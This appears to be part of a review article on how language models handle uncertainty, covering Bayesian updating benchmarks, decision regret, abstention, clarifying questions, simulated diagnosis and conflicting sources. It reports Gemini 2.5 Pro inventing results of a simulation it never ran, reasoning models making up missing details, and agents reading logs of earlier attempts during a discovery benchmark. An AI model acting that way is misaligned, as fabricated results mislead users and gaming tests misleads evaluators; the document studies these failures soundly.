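Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, it rates how well each animal fits all the answers so far. The researchers compared these ratings with a reference, which they computed by asking the model about each animal and question separately and multiplying the results. If the model gives a penguin 0.9 on one answer and 0.5 on another, it should give the penguin 0.45 on both together. Because the reference comes from the model's own ratings, a model isn't penalized for wrongly rating penguins as able to fly, as long as it does so consistently.

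Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known, which isn't always reasonable. A model's uncertainty about the size of a fox affects both its answer on whether a fox is larger than a cat and its answer on whether a fox weighs over five kilograms. The two answers tend to be right or wrong together, so the product is too low. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore be sensible, especially after many similar questions.

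The other game, ProteinWorld, has an exact reference against which to compare the model's beliefs. A program invents protein classes with names like Xylocorein and Nebulase, and gives each class a distribution of values for attributes such as a "Helix-Torsion Index". Because the proteins are invented, nothing about them can be in the training data. The model receives all the distributions, a prior, and the results of experiments on an unidentified protein. It then states the probability that the protein belongs to each class. In the full test, each of five worlds had eight classes, eight attributes and six possible experiments.

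In a smaller example with four equally likely classes, one experiment measured an index of −1.47. Each class has a normal distribution, or bell curve, for this index, and the height of its curve at −1.47 is the likelihood of that result. The likelihood is about 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. With thinking off, Gemma-4-31B assigned 64.3% to Xylocorein and 35.7% to Nebulase. With thinking on, it gave the exact answer.

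The study measures such errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the correct posterior p and the model's posterior q, adding up over all hypotheses h:

KL = Σ p(h) × ln(p(h) / q(h))

The measure is zero if the two agree. In the example, it is about 0.32 with thinking off. Because p comes first, it penalizes a model most for giving almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible. That is sensible for science, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the later evidence.

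None of the five models tested with thinking off updated accurately in either game. After a full series of experiments, they gave the right answer a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a program using exact Bayesian updating. This gap also includes the effect of the models choosing worse questions and experiments. On the protein task, the newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did no better than chance.

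Three of the models could also think before answering, and they improved greatly when they did so. Their KL divergence on the protein task was close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact program throughout. In 20 Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the remaining errors on the protein task were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the end. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

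### A simulation that never ran

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on each other through squares and other non-linear functions, and the experiments are noisy. No formula gives the posterior. The standard method is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random proteins of each class and counts how often they would produce the observed results.

Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation and correctly described how to set one up, but then made up results as though it had run the simulation. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average value of each attribute and ruled out two classes that were still quite possible. When they let it run code, it wrote a correct program that simulated a million proteins of each class.

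| Protein class | Invented simulation | Simulation forbidden | Code available | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With code, the model matched the reference program across the whole test, apart from small random simulation errors. Its understanding of the problem was the same with and without tools, so the weak results without them came from errors in carrying out the calculation, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiments.

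But the invented results are a worse failure than a slip in arithmetic, because a user who read the sound description of the method would have no reason to doubt the numbers. Gemma-4-31B instead recognised that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the study doesn't test whether newer models still invent results.

### From a belief to a decision

A doctor or a factory manager usually wants a decision, and a good probability doesn't guarantee a good one. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* asked models how likely events on a prediction market were, then let them bet. The models often didn't even bet in the direction their stated probabilities implied. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that someone can sincerely act on beliefs that are not fully consistent with each other, so testing whether a model's beliefs are coherent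 isn't enough to tell whether it acts on them.

In September 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to separate the two kinds of error. They compare three actions: the best one given the correct probability, the one that the model's stated probability implies, and the one that the model takes. If L is the expected cost of an action, always calculated with the correct probability, then

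belief loss = L(implied action) − L(best action)

optimisation residual = L(action taken) − L(implied action)

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

When one machine has rejected a lamp, the correct probability that the lamp is faulty is 0.47. Discarding a good lamp costs $3 and selling a faulty one costs $7. The expected cost of discarding this lamp is 0.53 × 3 = $1.59, and the expected cost of selling it is 0.47 × 7 = $3.29, so discarding it is better. With these costs, discarding is better whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%.

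| Stated probability | Action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | sell | $1.70 | $0 | $1.70 |
| 47% | sell | $0 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| 20% | discard | $1.70 | −$1.70 | $0 |
| 80% | discard | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last two rows show why good decisions are weak evidence of good beliefs. In the third, the action contradicts the stated belief and happens to be right. In the fourth, the model neglects the base rate and answers 80% instead of 47%, but both are above the threshold, so the error doesn't change the action. Sun and colleagues therefore repeat each problem with nine pairs of costs, which move the threshold from 10% to 90%. An answer of 80% then leads to the wrong action when the threshold is 50%, 60% or 70%.

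They first tested current models on tables of past cases. Each case had up to five yes/no features and an outcome, and the model had to judge a new case. With one feature or none, several models with thinking on, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no errors at all. With more features, small losses appeared. The figures below are fractions of the largest possible regret:

| GPT-5.5 | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
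|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, thinking off | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Three features, thinking on | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Five features, thinking off | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Five features, thinking on | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |

With thinking off, most of GPT-5.5's regret came from choosing an action that didn't fit its stated belief. Even when given the correct probability, the model chose the matching action only 87–90% of the time. With thinking on, it did so reliably.

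The losses that remain with thinking on may not be errors. The researchers generated the outcomes so that only the number of features present mattered, but the prompt didn't mention this, so a model could reasonably look only at past cases with exactly the same features. When the researchers used the frequency among those exact matches as the reference, GPT-5.5's total regret with thinking on fell to about zero, so the model seems to have correctly estimated that frequency instead of the one based on the number of features.

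### Rewarding decisions without beliefs

Sun and colleagues then used the same measures to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One version earned rewards for accurate probabilities, another for good decisions, and a third for each on different examples. On a weather task, the model read a description of atmospheric conditions and had to judge the chance of serious hail, or decide whether to issue a warning. An expert-designed statistical model of severe weather supplied the correct probabilities. Training changed the scores as follows, with negative numbers meaning improvement:

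| Rewarded for | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 |
| Decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 |
| Both | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 |

Rewarding the model for its decisions produced the best decisions but barely improved its probabilities. The reward depends only on the action, so it doesn't encourage the model to state an accurate probability. The model can learn to go directly from the weather and the costs to a warning, which Sun and colleagues call a shortcut policy. Their results on a second format fit this explanation. When the model had to state its probability before deciding in the same conversation, training on decisions reduced total regret by only 0.032. Presumably the poor probability it had just stated influenced its decision.

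The model trained on probabilities had the reverse problem. When asked for a decision in a new conversation, it made little use of what it had learned, and its total regret fell by 0.024. Regret fell by 0.111 when the probability it had stated was in its context.

"Shortcut" may understate what the decision-trained model learned. On the task with tables of past cases, models trained with four pairs of costs also made better decisions with five pairs they hadn't seen. To switch from one action to the other at the right point as the costs change, a model needs some internal quantity that works like a probability. It may have a fairly good one that isn't reflected in the numbers it states. Sun and colleagues measure only what the model reports, so we can't tell from their data whether it lacks a belief or has one it doesn't report.

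### Learning from an uncertain teacher

Another experiment looked for the model's beliefs in its internal workings. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend flights by imitating a program that applies Bayes' rule, a method called Bayesian teaching. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommends one, then learns which one the user preferred. Over the rounds, it should work out how much the user cares about each feature.

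The program often guesses wrong in early rounds, when it has seen few choices. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the program's guesses with one trained on the flights that users really preferred, which are right by definition. The version trained on the guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the right answers. The original model was near the chance level of 33%.

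The comparison favours the first model, since it learned from the program that sets the standard. Still, the program might be a better teacher despite being imperfect, because the user's real choice in the first round depends on preferences the assistant can't know yet. A model trained on that choice learns from an answer its evidence doesn't support, while the program's guesses show what someone should conclude from the evidence so far.

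Tsvilodub and colleagues also read estimates of the user's preferences out of the models' hidden states and then altered those states. They checked whether recommendations changed when the new belief implied a change and stayed the same when it didn't. The model trained on the program's guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, while the other model did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Like the swap of Texas for California, this is evidence about how a model reaches its answer, and it suggests that the first model partly used a belief to choose. But the researchers had to alter many positions and layers at once, and the effect was incomplete.

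### Evidence that arrives in pieces

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent evidence doesn't matter. If one machine rejects a lamp and the other passes it, the probability of a fault is about 16%, whichever machine tested it first. Language models often break this rule. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning from a Bayesian viewpoint, notes that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. The flight models' accuracy, however, didn't change significantly when the researchers shuffled the earlier rounds.

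A related rule is that nobody should expect their own belief to move in a particular direction. Before the first check, a lamp has a 10% chance of being faulty. There is a 17% chance that the machine will reject it, which would raise the probability of a fault to 47%. There is an 83% chance that the machine will pass it, which would lower that probability to 2.4%. The weighted average of the two updated probabilities is still 10%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In 2024, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* reported violations of it in models learning from examples in the prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that when models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, their probabilities drifted at first, even without new evidence.

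Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, followed beliefs turn by turn through a conversation. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In the simplest task, the model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

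(h + 1) / (t + 2)

After eight heads in ten flips, this is 9/12, or 75%. Small models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while larger models often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 100%.

The researchers describe the larger models as overconfident, but the prompt asked them to predict the next flip, not state a probability. The score was the probability that the model would answer "heads". If a coin comes up heads 75% of the time, a model will be right most often if it always answers "heads". Such a model would look overconfident even if it had estimated the bias perfectly.

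In another task, models read a new user's film ratings and had to infer which of four types of viewer the user was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Error was measured as the total variation distance from the correct answer, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The largest Llama model inferred the type of viewer better than the smallest did, with an error of 45 points compared with 61, but predicted the rating worse, with an error of 53 points compared with 28. Part of the error was unavoidable, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film, while the correct answer was calculated from the full distribution.

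The evidence was hardest to interpret in a medical task where simulated patients described their symptoms over several messages. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models classed between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. That might be a defensible way to avoid missing an emergency in a clinic, but the task was to name the right level of urgency.

These results come from older models that answered immediately. Filbry and colleagues also tested a Qwen 2.5 model with thinking off, which did badly too. Thinking removed most of the errors in ProteinWorld, so BayesBench needs repeating with current reasoning models before anyone draws conclusions about them.

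### Estimating what nobody has written down

Real problems rarely come with priors and error rates, so Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested in *OpenEstimate* whether models can supply their own. They calculated 178 statistics from public health data, company records and job advertisements, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. They chose most of the conditions at random, so few of these figures are likely to appear in any text. A model that knows something about diabetes and body weight should still be able to make a reasonable estimate.

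The models had to answer with a probability distribution rather than a single number. The researchers also estimated each statistic from a few randomly chosen people, companies or jobs. The models' estimates were about as accurate as those based on five observations. Estimates from o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, beat five-observation estimates in 74% of cases on health, 51% on companies and 37% on jobs. Adding o4-mini's distribution to five observations improved on the observations alone in about 70% of cases in all three areas, so the models contributed useful knowledge.

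To check calibration, the researchers divided each stated distribution into four equally probable parts. If a model is calibrated, the true value should fall into each part about 25% of the time. It fell into the lowest part too often, so the models tended to overestimate. They were also overconfident about companies. A bell curve has 80% of its probability within about 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but even the best models needed three standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values. A model's confidence was also only weakly related to its accuracy, except on the health questions.

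Changing the prompts or the amount of reasoning made no important difference for the two models the researchers tried it on. In ProteinWorld, by contrast, written reasoning removed nearly all the error. Longer reasoning helps more with a calculation whose inputs are in the prompt than with deciding what the inputs should be.

### When the problem doesn't specify the formula

In the protein task, the model has to find the relevant figures in a long description, recognise which quantities are likelihoods, and carry results from one experiment to the next. On the hard version, it also has to recognise that no formula exists and write a program for that particular set of dependencies. Models that do this are reasoning about uncertainty if reasoning means conforming to a norm. In Chollet's terms, most of the task is still filling in a template, because the prompt lists the possible classes and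 gives the probability of every result.

In an ordinary problem, the solver has to supply those parts. If the factory's two machines use the same type of sensor, they may make the same mistakes. If they always agree, the second rejection adds nothing and the answer stays at 47%. If their mistakes are independent, the answer is 88%. Bayes' rule gives both answers, but choosing between them requires knowledge of how the sensors fail, so a solver can make a bad assumption and still do the mathematics correctly.

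Success with complete information is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reasoning about uncertainty in general. Chen and colleagues' results suggest the same, since exact updating on bad assumptions often did worse than a rule of thumb. OpenEstimate is closer to an ordinary problem, but it tests a model's starting estimate more than its response to evidence, and the models it evaluated are from 2025 or earlier.

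Testers could connect the two kinds of problem by removing information from a fully specified one a piece at a time. They might first leave out whether the machines' mistakes are independent, then how often each machine is wrong. The problem would no longer have a single correct answer, but testers could still calculate the range that the remaining facts allow. A model that has only learned the formula will probably keep answering 88%. One that understands why the formula works should give a lower or less definite answer when told that both machines use the same sensor.

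## Asking for missing information and declining to answer

A solver that doesn't know whether the factory's two machines share a sensor can give a range of probabilities or ask. In other problems it can run an experiment, or decline to answer if it has no way to get the missing fact. Tests of these abilities leave out something the answer depends on, then check whether the model notices and how it responds.

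### What a question is worth

Expected information gain measures how much a question will reduce a solver's uncertainty on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is measured in bits:

H = −Σ p(h) × log2 p(h)

With N equally likely hypotheses, this is log2 N, so eight hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits. The expected gain from a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

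gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose there are eight equally likely animals, four of which can fly, so the initial entropy is 3 bits. "Can it fly?" leaves four animals whatever the answer, which reduces the entropy to 2 bits, a gain of 1 bit. "Is it a penguin?" has a one in eight chance of ending the game and otherwise leaves seven animals, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. Its expected gain is 3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81), or 0.54 bits. The first question is better, even though only the second can end the game immediately. The calculation needs accurate probabilities, so a model that updates its probabilities badly in 20 Questions will also tend to ask worse questions.

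A good question can leave the solver less certain. Before the first check, the lamp has a 10% chance of being faulty, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. A rejection raises the chance to 47% and the entropy to almost 1 bit. The check is still worth making, because most lamps pass, and a pass lowers the entropy to 0.16 bits. Averaged over both outcomes, the check reduces entropy by 0.16 bits too.

Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer would affect a decision. If eight equally likely diseases all need the same treatment, a test that distinguishes them perfectly yields 3 bits of information but doesn't change the patient's treatment.

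### One missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems that are each missing one fact needed to solve them. In a simple example, Janet has some eggs and eats one, and the question is how many are left. The model chooses what to ask from a list of options. It should ask how many eggs Janet started with. Asking how many she ate is useless, and "no questions needed" is wrong.

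Other problems give rules about an imaginary person, for example that anyone jittery and strange is also stubborn, and the question is whether she has some other property. In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
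| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

Problem size probably explains much of the difference. The maths problems have three or four variables on average, while the logic problems have 38 and the planning problems 46. An ordinary search program that looked ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

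Li and colleagues argue that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to know what is missing from it. To test this, they kept only the problems for which a model had solved at least one complete version. On the logic problems, accuracy at choosing questions hardly changed. But this filter is weak, because the complete logic problems have true-or-false answers and a model needs to get only one version right. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that chose the right question 0.1% of the time, passed the filter on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems.

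The planning results are better evidence, since a model is unlikely to guess a whole plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved complete versions of 4,273 problems but chose the right question for only 53.8% of them when information was missing. Still, choosing the question takes more work than solving the problem. To know that it matters whether block D is on block B, a solver has to find the shortest plan in each case and see that the plans differ.

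In another experiment, models received a mix of complete and incomplete problems and were told to say "not sure" when information was missing. Information was missing from 41.8% of the planning problems, but when asked directly, GPT-4o said "not sure" in 0.7% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%. Noticing that something was missing correlated only weakly with identifying what it was.

These experiments ended in March 2025. Later models carry out long calculations much more reliably, so scores for choosing which question to ask have probably risen. It is harder to predict whether later models answer "not sure" more often, because that may depend less on skill than on what training rewarded.

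### Questions with no good answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They distinguish six reasons why a model should abstain:

| Reason | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many people will live on Mars in 2300? |
| The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
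| The answer may have changed since training | Who won yesterday's match? |
| The answer depends on the person | Is jazz better than opera? |
| The situation lacks a necessary detail | How many eggs does Janet have left? |
| The user's meaning is unclear | How far is it to Springfield? |

A model can abstain without refusing to help. If a dog's prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give her, a model can say that the dose depends on her weight, ask what she weighs, or explain how to calculate the dose. Kirichenko and colleagues count all of these as abstention. That is fair to the models, but the score doesn't distinguish a helpful question from a bare "I don't know".

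The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did only slightly better than small ones.

The most surprising finding is that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain. The researchers compared two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models from which they had been fine-tuned. Abstention dropped by 24% on average, and it dropped even on mathematics problems with necessary details deleted, although s1.1 had become better at solving complete problems. The reasoning models often made up the missing details.

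The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer. This is unlikely to have made abstention worse, because s1.1 abstained at least as often when they allowed it only 512 tokens. They attribute the problem to training that rewards definite answers. In a separate series of models, Tülu 3, abstention also got worse after a stage of training that rewarded answers a program could check.

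The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer. They might have noticed that information was missing and failed to say so, as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes from a study of such models' internal representations. The written doubts alone are poor evidence of this, though, because models also express doubt about questions they can answer from the information given. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the chain as abstention, they also counted more answerable questions as abstentions, particularly with s1.1, whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

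A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that described when not to answer made the models abstain considerably more often. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But an instruction can't supply an ability that is entirely absent, so some of the failures must have come from how the models interpreted their task.

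The comparison of two pairs of models from early 2025 is weak evidence about current reasoning models. Evidence from 2026 is only indirect, such as Gemma-4-31B recognising that it couldn't run the protein simulation.

### Ordering tests for a simulated patient

Doctors rarely have all the facts at the start, but they can usually get more. A Microsoft study published in Science in October 2026 tests this process. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study, and an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

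"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. The model being tested first reads a summary of two or three sentences. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and releases a finding only if the first model specifically requests it. A third compares the diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if any difference wouldn't change treatment much.

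If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the solver was on the wrong track. The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so invented results could also give it away. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities, another picks tests that distinguish between them, and the others challenge the leading diagnosis, control costs and check the orders. In the Science study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, while physicians with access to reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

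The gap is this large partly because the physicians were generalists. The Korean news article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. It also reports that physicians without reference materials scored only 22%.

The simulation shows more about the process than a multiple-choice exam does, because it records every request and its cost. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model working alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO organising its work, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly, at $2,397 per case. Accuracy alone would not distinguish ordering a few informative tests from ordering nearly everything. The figures also suggest that at this level of spending the five roles mainly improved the choice of tests, since o3 was almost as accurate without them.

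The record doesn't show why the system chose a test. The model is instructed to update probabilities after each finding, but that doesn't show that it does so correctly. It might also recognise a published case from its training data and order the confirming test at once, which would look like skilled diagnosis. To reduce this risk, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases for testing, many of which had appeared after the models' training data ended.

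Journals favour unusual patients, so a solver that suspects rare diseases everywhere could do well on journal cases but order too many tests for other patients. The emergency cases partly test for this. Every simulated case also ends in a diagnosis, so the test measures how well a system asks for information but not whether it can say that the evidence is insufficient. The simulation doesn't establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

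### Discovering the laws of an invented world

Models' training data includes medical knowledge, even if it doesn't cover a particular patient. To test whether agents can discover something that isn't in their training data, the British research funding agency ARIA built five virtual worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe the results in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*. The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. Each has about five rules, which ARIA keeps secret so that they don't end up in training data.

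An agent called Albert gets three to six instruments and up to 24 hours. It makes initial observations, proposes several hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment and repeats the cycle until it submits a theory. It proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments and runs them in separate steps, so the researchers can often tell which step went wrong.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, compared with two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other worlds, neither found more than three of the five rules. The successes are good evidence against the view that models can only recover rules they have already seen. But each score is the best of three attempts, so a model that solved a world in only half of its runs would still get full marks seven times out of eight.

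In early runs, some agents ran experiments but also found logs of previous attempts on the computer and tried to read them. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this irrational, since old logs are useful evidence. Reading them may even have been the best move by expected information gain, because a log can contain the results of many experiments and takes almost no effort to read. But it ruins the test, because the agent is looking up a discovery it was supposed to make, so the researchers isolated the runs from each other.

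A second task tested whether agents stop experimenting at the right time. The agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best material it can. Measurements are noisy, so a mixture may look promising only because of a lucky reading, and every experiment after the first 15 lowers the score. When the agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 made better materials on average than the other models but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Which strategy is better depends on how much an experiment costs.

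### When guessing pays

Whether a model should guess or decline also depends on a price. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. A model whose answer is right with probability p can expect p − c(1 − p) points for giving it, so it should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If the penalty is one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is three points, only when it is more than 75% sure.

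Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets ten right, while the other declines to answer them.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The usual scoring doesn't penalise wrong answers, so it ranks a model that guesses above one that declines to answer, even if the guessing model has no more knowledge. Training that uses the same rule teaches models to guess. ARIA's scoring has the same weakness, because an agent that finds three rules and invents two false ones gets the same score as an agent that reports only the three. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and want to penalise false claims in future versions.

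Rewarding only abstention would be just as bad, since a model could get perfect recall on unanswerable questions by declining every question. A test therefore needs answerable questions too. Kirichenko and colleagues included them and found that models seldom declined questions they should have answered.

A penalty works only if the model is told about it and can estimate its chance of being right. A model that guesses too often may be overconfident, or it may answer even when it estimates that chance as low. Testers could distinguish these by asking for a probability with each answer and repeating the questions with different penalties, as Sun and colleagues did with the consequences of a decision. If a model gives a 40% probability of being right and still answers when a mistake loses three points, overconfidence doesn't explain why it answered.

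## Answering when sources disagree

Tests of asking and abstaining leave out information needed to solve the problem. A model that searches the web often has the opposite difficulty, because it finds several documents that give different answers. How it should respond depends on why the answers differ.

### Why documents give different answers

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with an average of nine Google results each. Two annotators classified any disagreement among the results and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome. These are examples of the four kinds they distinguish:

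| Kind | Question | Answers in the documents | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What does CI mean in police work? | Confidential informant; circle inspector | Give both meanings, without presenting them as a dispute |
| Outdated facts | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | Give the most recent figure |
| Difference of opinion | Is unlimited holiday good for employees? | Arguments on both sides | Summarise both sides neutrally |
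| Real contradiction | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | Work out which is right and give that |

Sources can seem to contradict each other when a question is ambiguous. Search results for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles refer to different events in the company's history. *Who's Who* (2024) builds a benchmark from such cases by grouping people and things that share a name on Wikipedia and asking about a property they all have, such as a date of birth. The dates refer to different events, people or things, so a model that picks one of them hasn't resolved a conflict.

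In the *Prison Break* example, another document gives 30 May as the date of the last episode, which probably explains the mistake. A model's rejection of the date is better justified if it uses this evidence than if it merely relies on the other website.

The category for opinions also includes contradictory research, for which a neutral summary may be too cautious. Whether paracetamol works better than a placebo, for example, is a question of fact, and a large, careful trial should count for more than a small one.

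The annotators found only five cases of misinformation, compared with 62 of outdated facts and 115 of differing opinions or findings. The researchers had chosen questions likely to produce disagreement, so these proportions don't represent the web as a whole. They suspect that search engines keep most false pages out of the top results. Benchmark makers who want to test models on falsehoods therefore usually write the falsehoods themselves.

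A document can also contradict the model's stored knowledge. To find out what the model would have answered from that knowledge, testers have to ask the question without the document first. Stored knowledge doesn't come with a publisher and a date as a website does, so the model can judge its own answer only by how confident it is and how often such answers are right.

### What each source is worth

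In the museum item, the website lists the museum as closed on Tuesdays and a guidebook lists it as open. Suppose museum websites are right about opening hours 90% of the time and guidebooks 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the museum is closed, the chance of seeing these two reports is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If it is open, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. By Bayes' rule,

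P(closed) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

Suppose two more guidebooks also list the museum as open. If all three authors checked for themselves, the two chances become 0.9 × 0.3³ = 0.0243 and 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0343, and the probability that the museum is closed falls to 41%. If the new guidebooks copied the first, they add no evidence, and the probability stays at 79%.

A model that counts documents answers "open" in both cases, by three to one. Testers can expose this shortcut by changing only where the guidebooks got their information.

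Agreement between independent sources is even stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If a question had ten equally likely answers and mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, three guidebooks would rarely make the same mistake, and the website's answer would have less than a 1% chance of being right.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the content of the reports can give the correct probability both when the reports are copies and when they come from independent sources. This is because the correct probability differs between the two cases even though the reports are identical. A fair test item therefore has to state where the reports came from or give the model enough clues to infer it.

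### Copies and partial copies

Real documents often fall between the two extremes, for example when three journalists interview the same witness and each makes a few mistakes of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, created problems in which two sources each produce three reports. Each report has a 65% chance of being right, and the researchers varied how strongly errors were correlated between reports from the same source. The prompt gives all these figures, so the correct probability can be calculated exactly.

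The researchers calculated how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports:

| | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol were almost exactly right. Haiku counted too much of the evidence twice, and treated even three perfect copies of a report as almost three separate reports. Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol were reasoning at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off, so the difference may be due to written reasoning as much as to the models.

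A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this by asking the models to use only the first report from each source. This improved Haiku's answers when the reports were perfect copies, but it made Haiku, Opus and Sol worse when the reports' errors were independent, because it discarded useful evidence. Counting each source once is therefore also a shortcut, though it fails on different items than counting documents does.

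### Recognising a good source and relying on it

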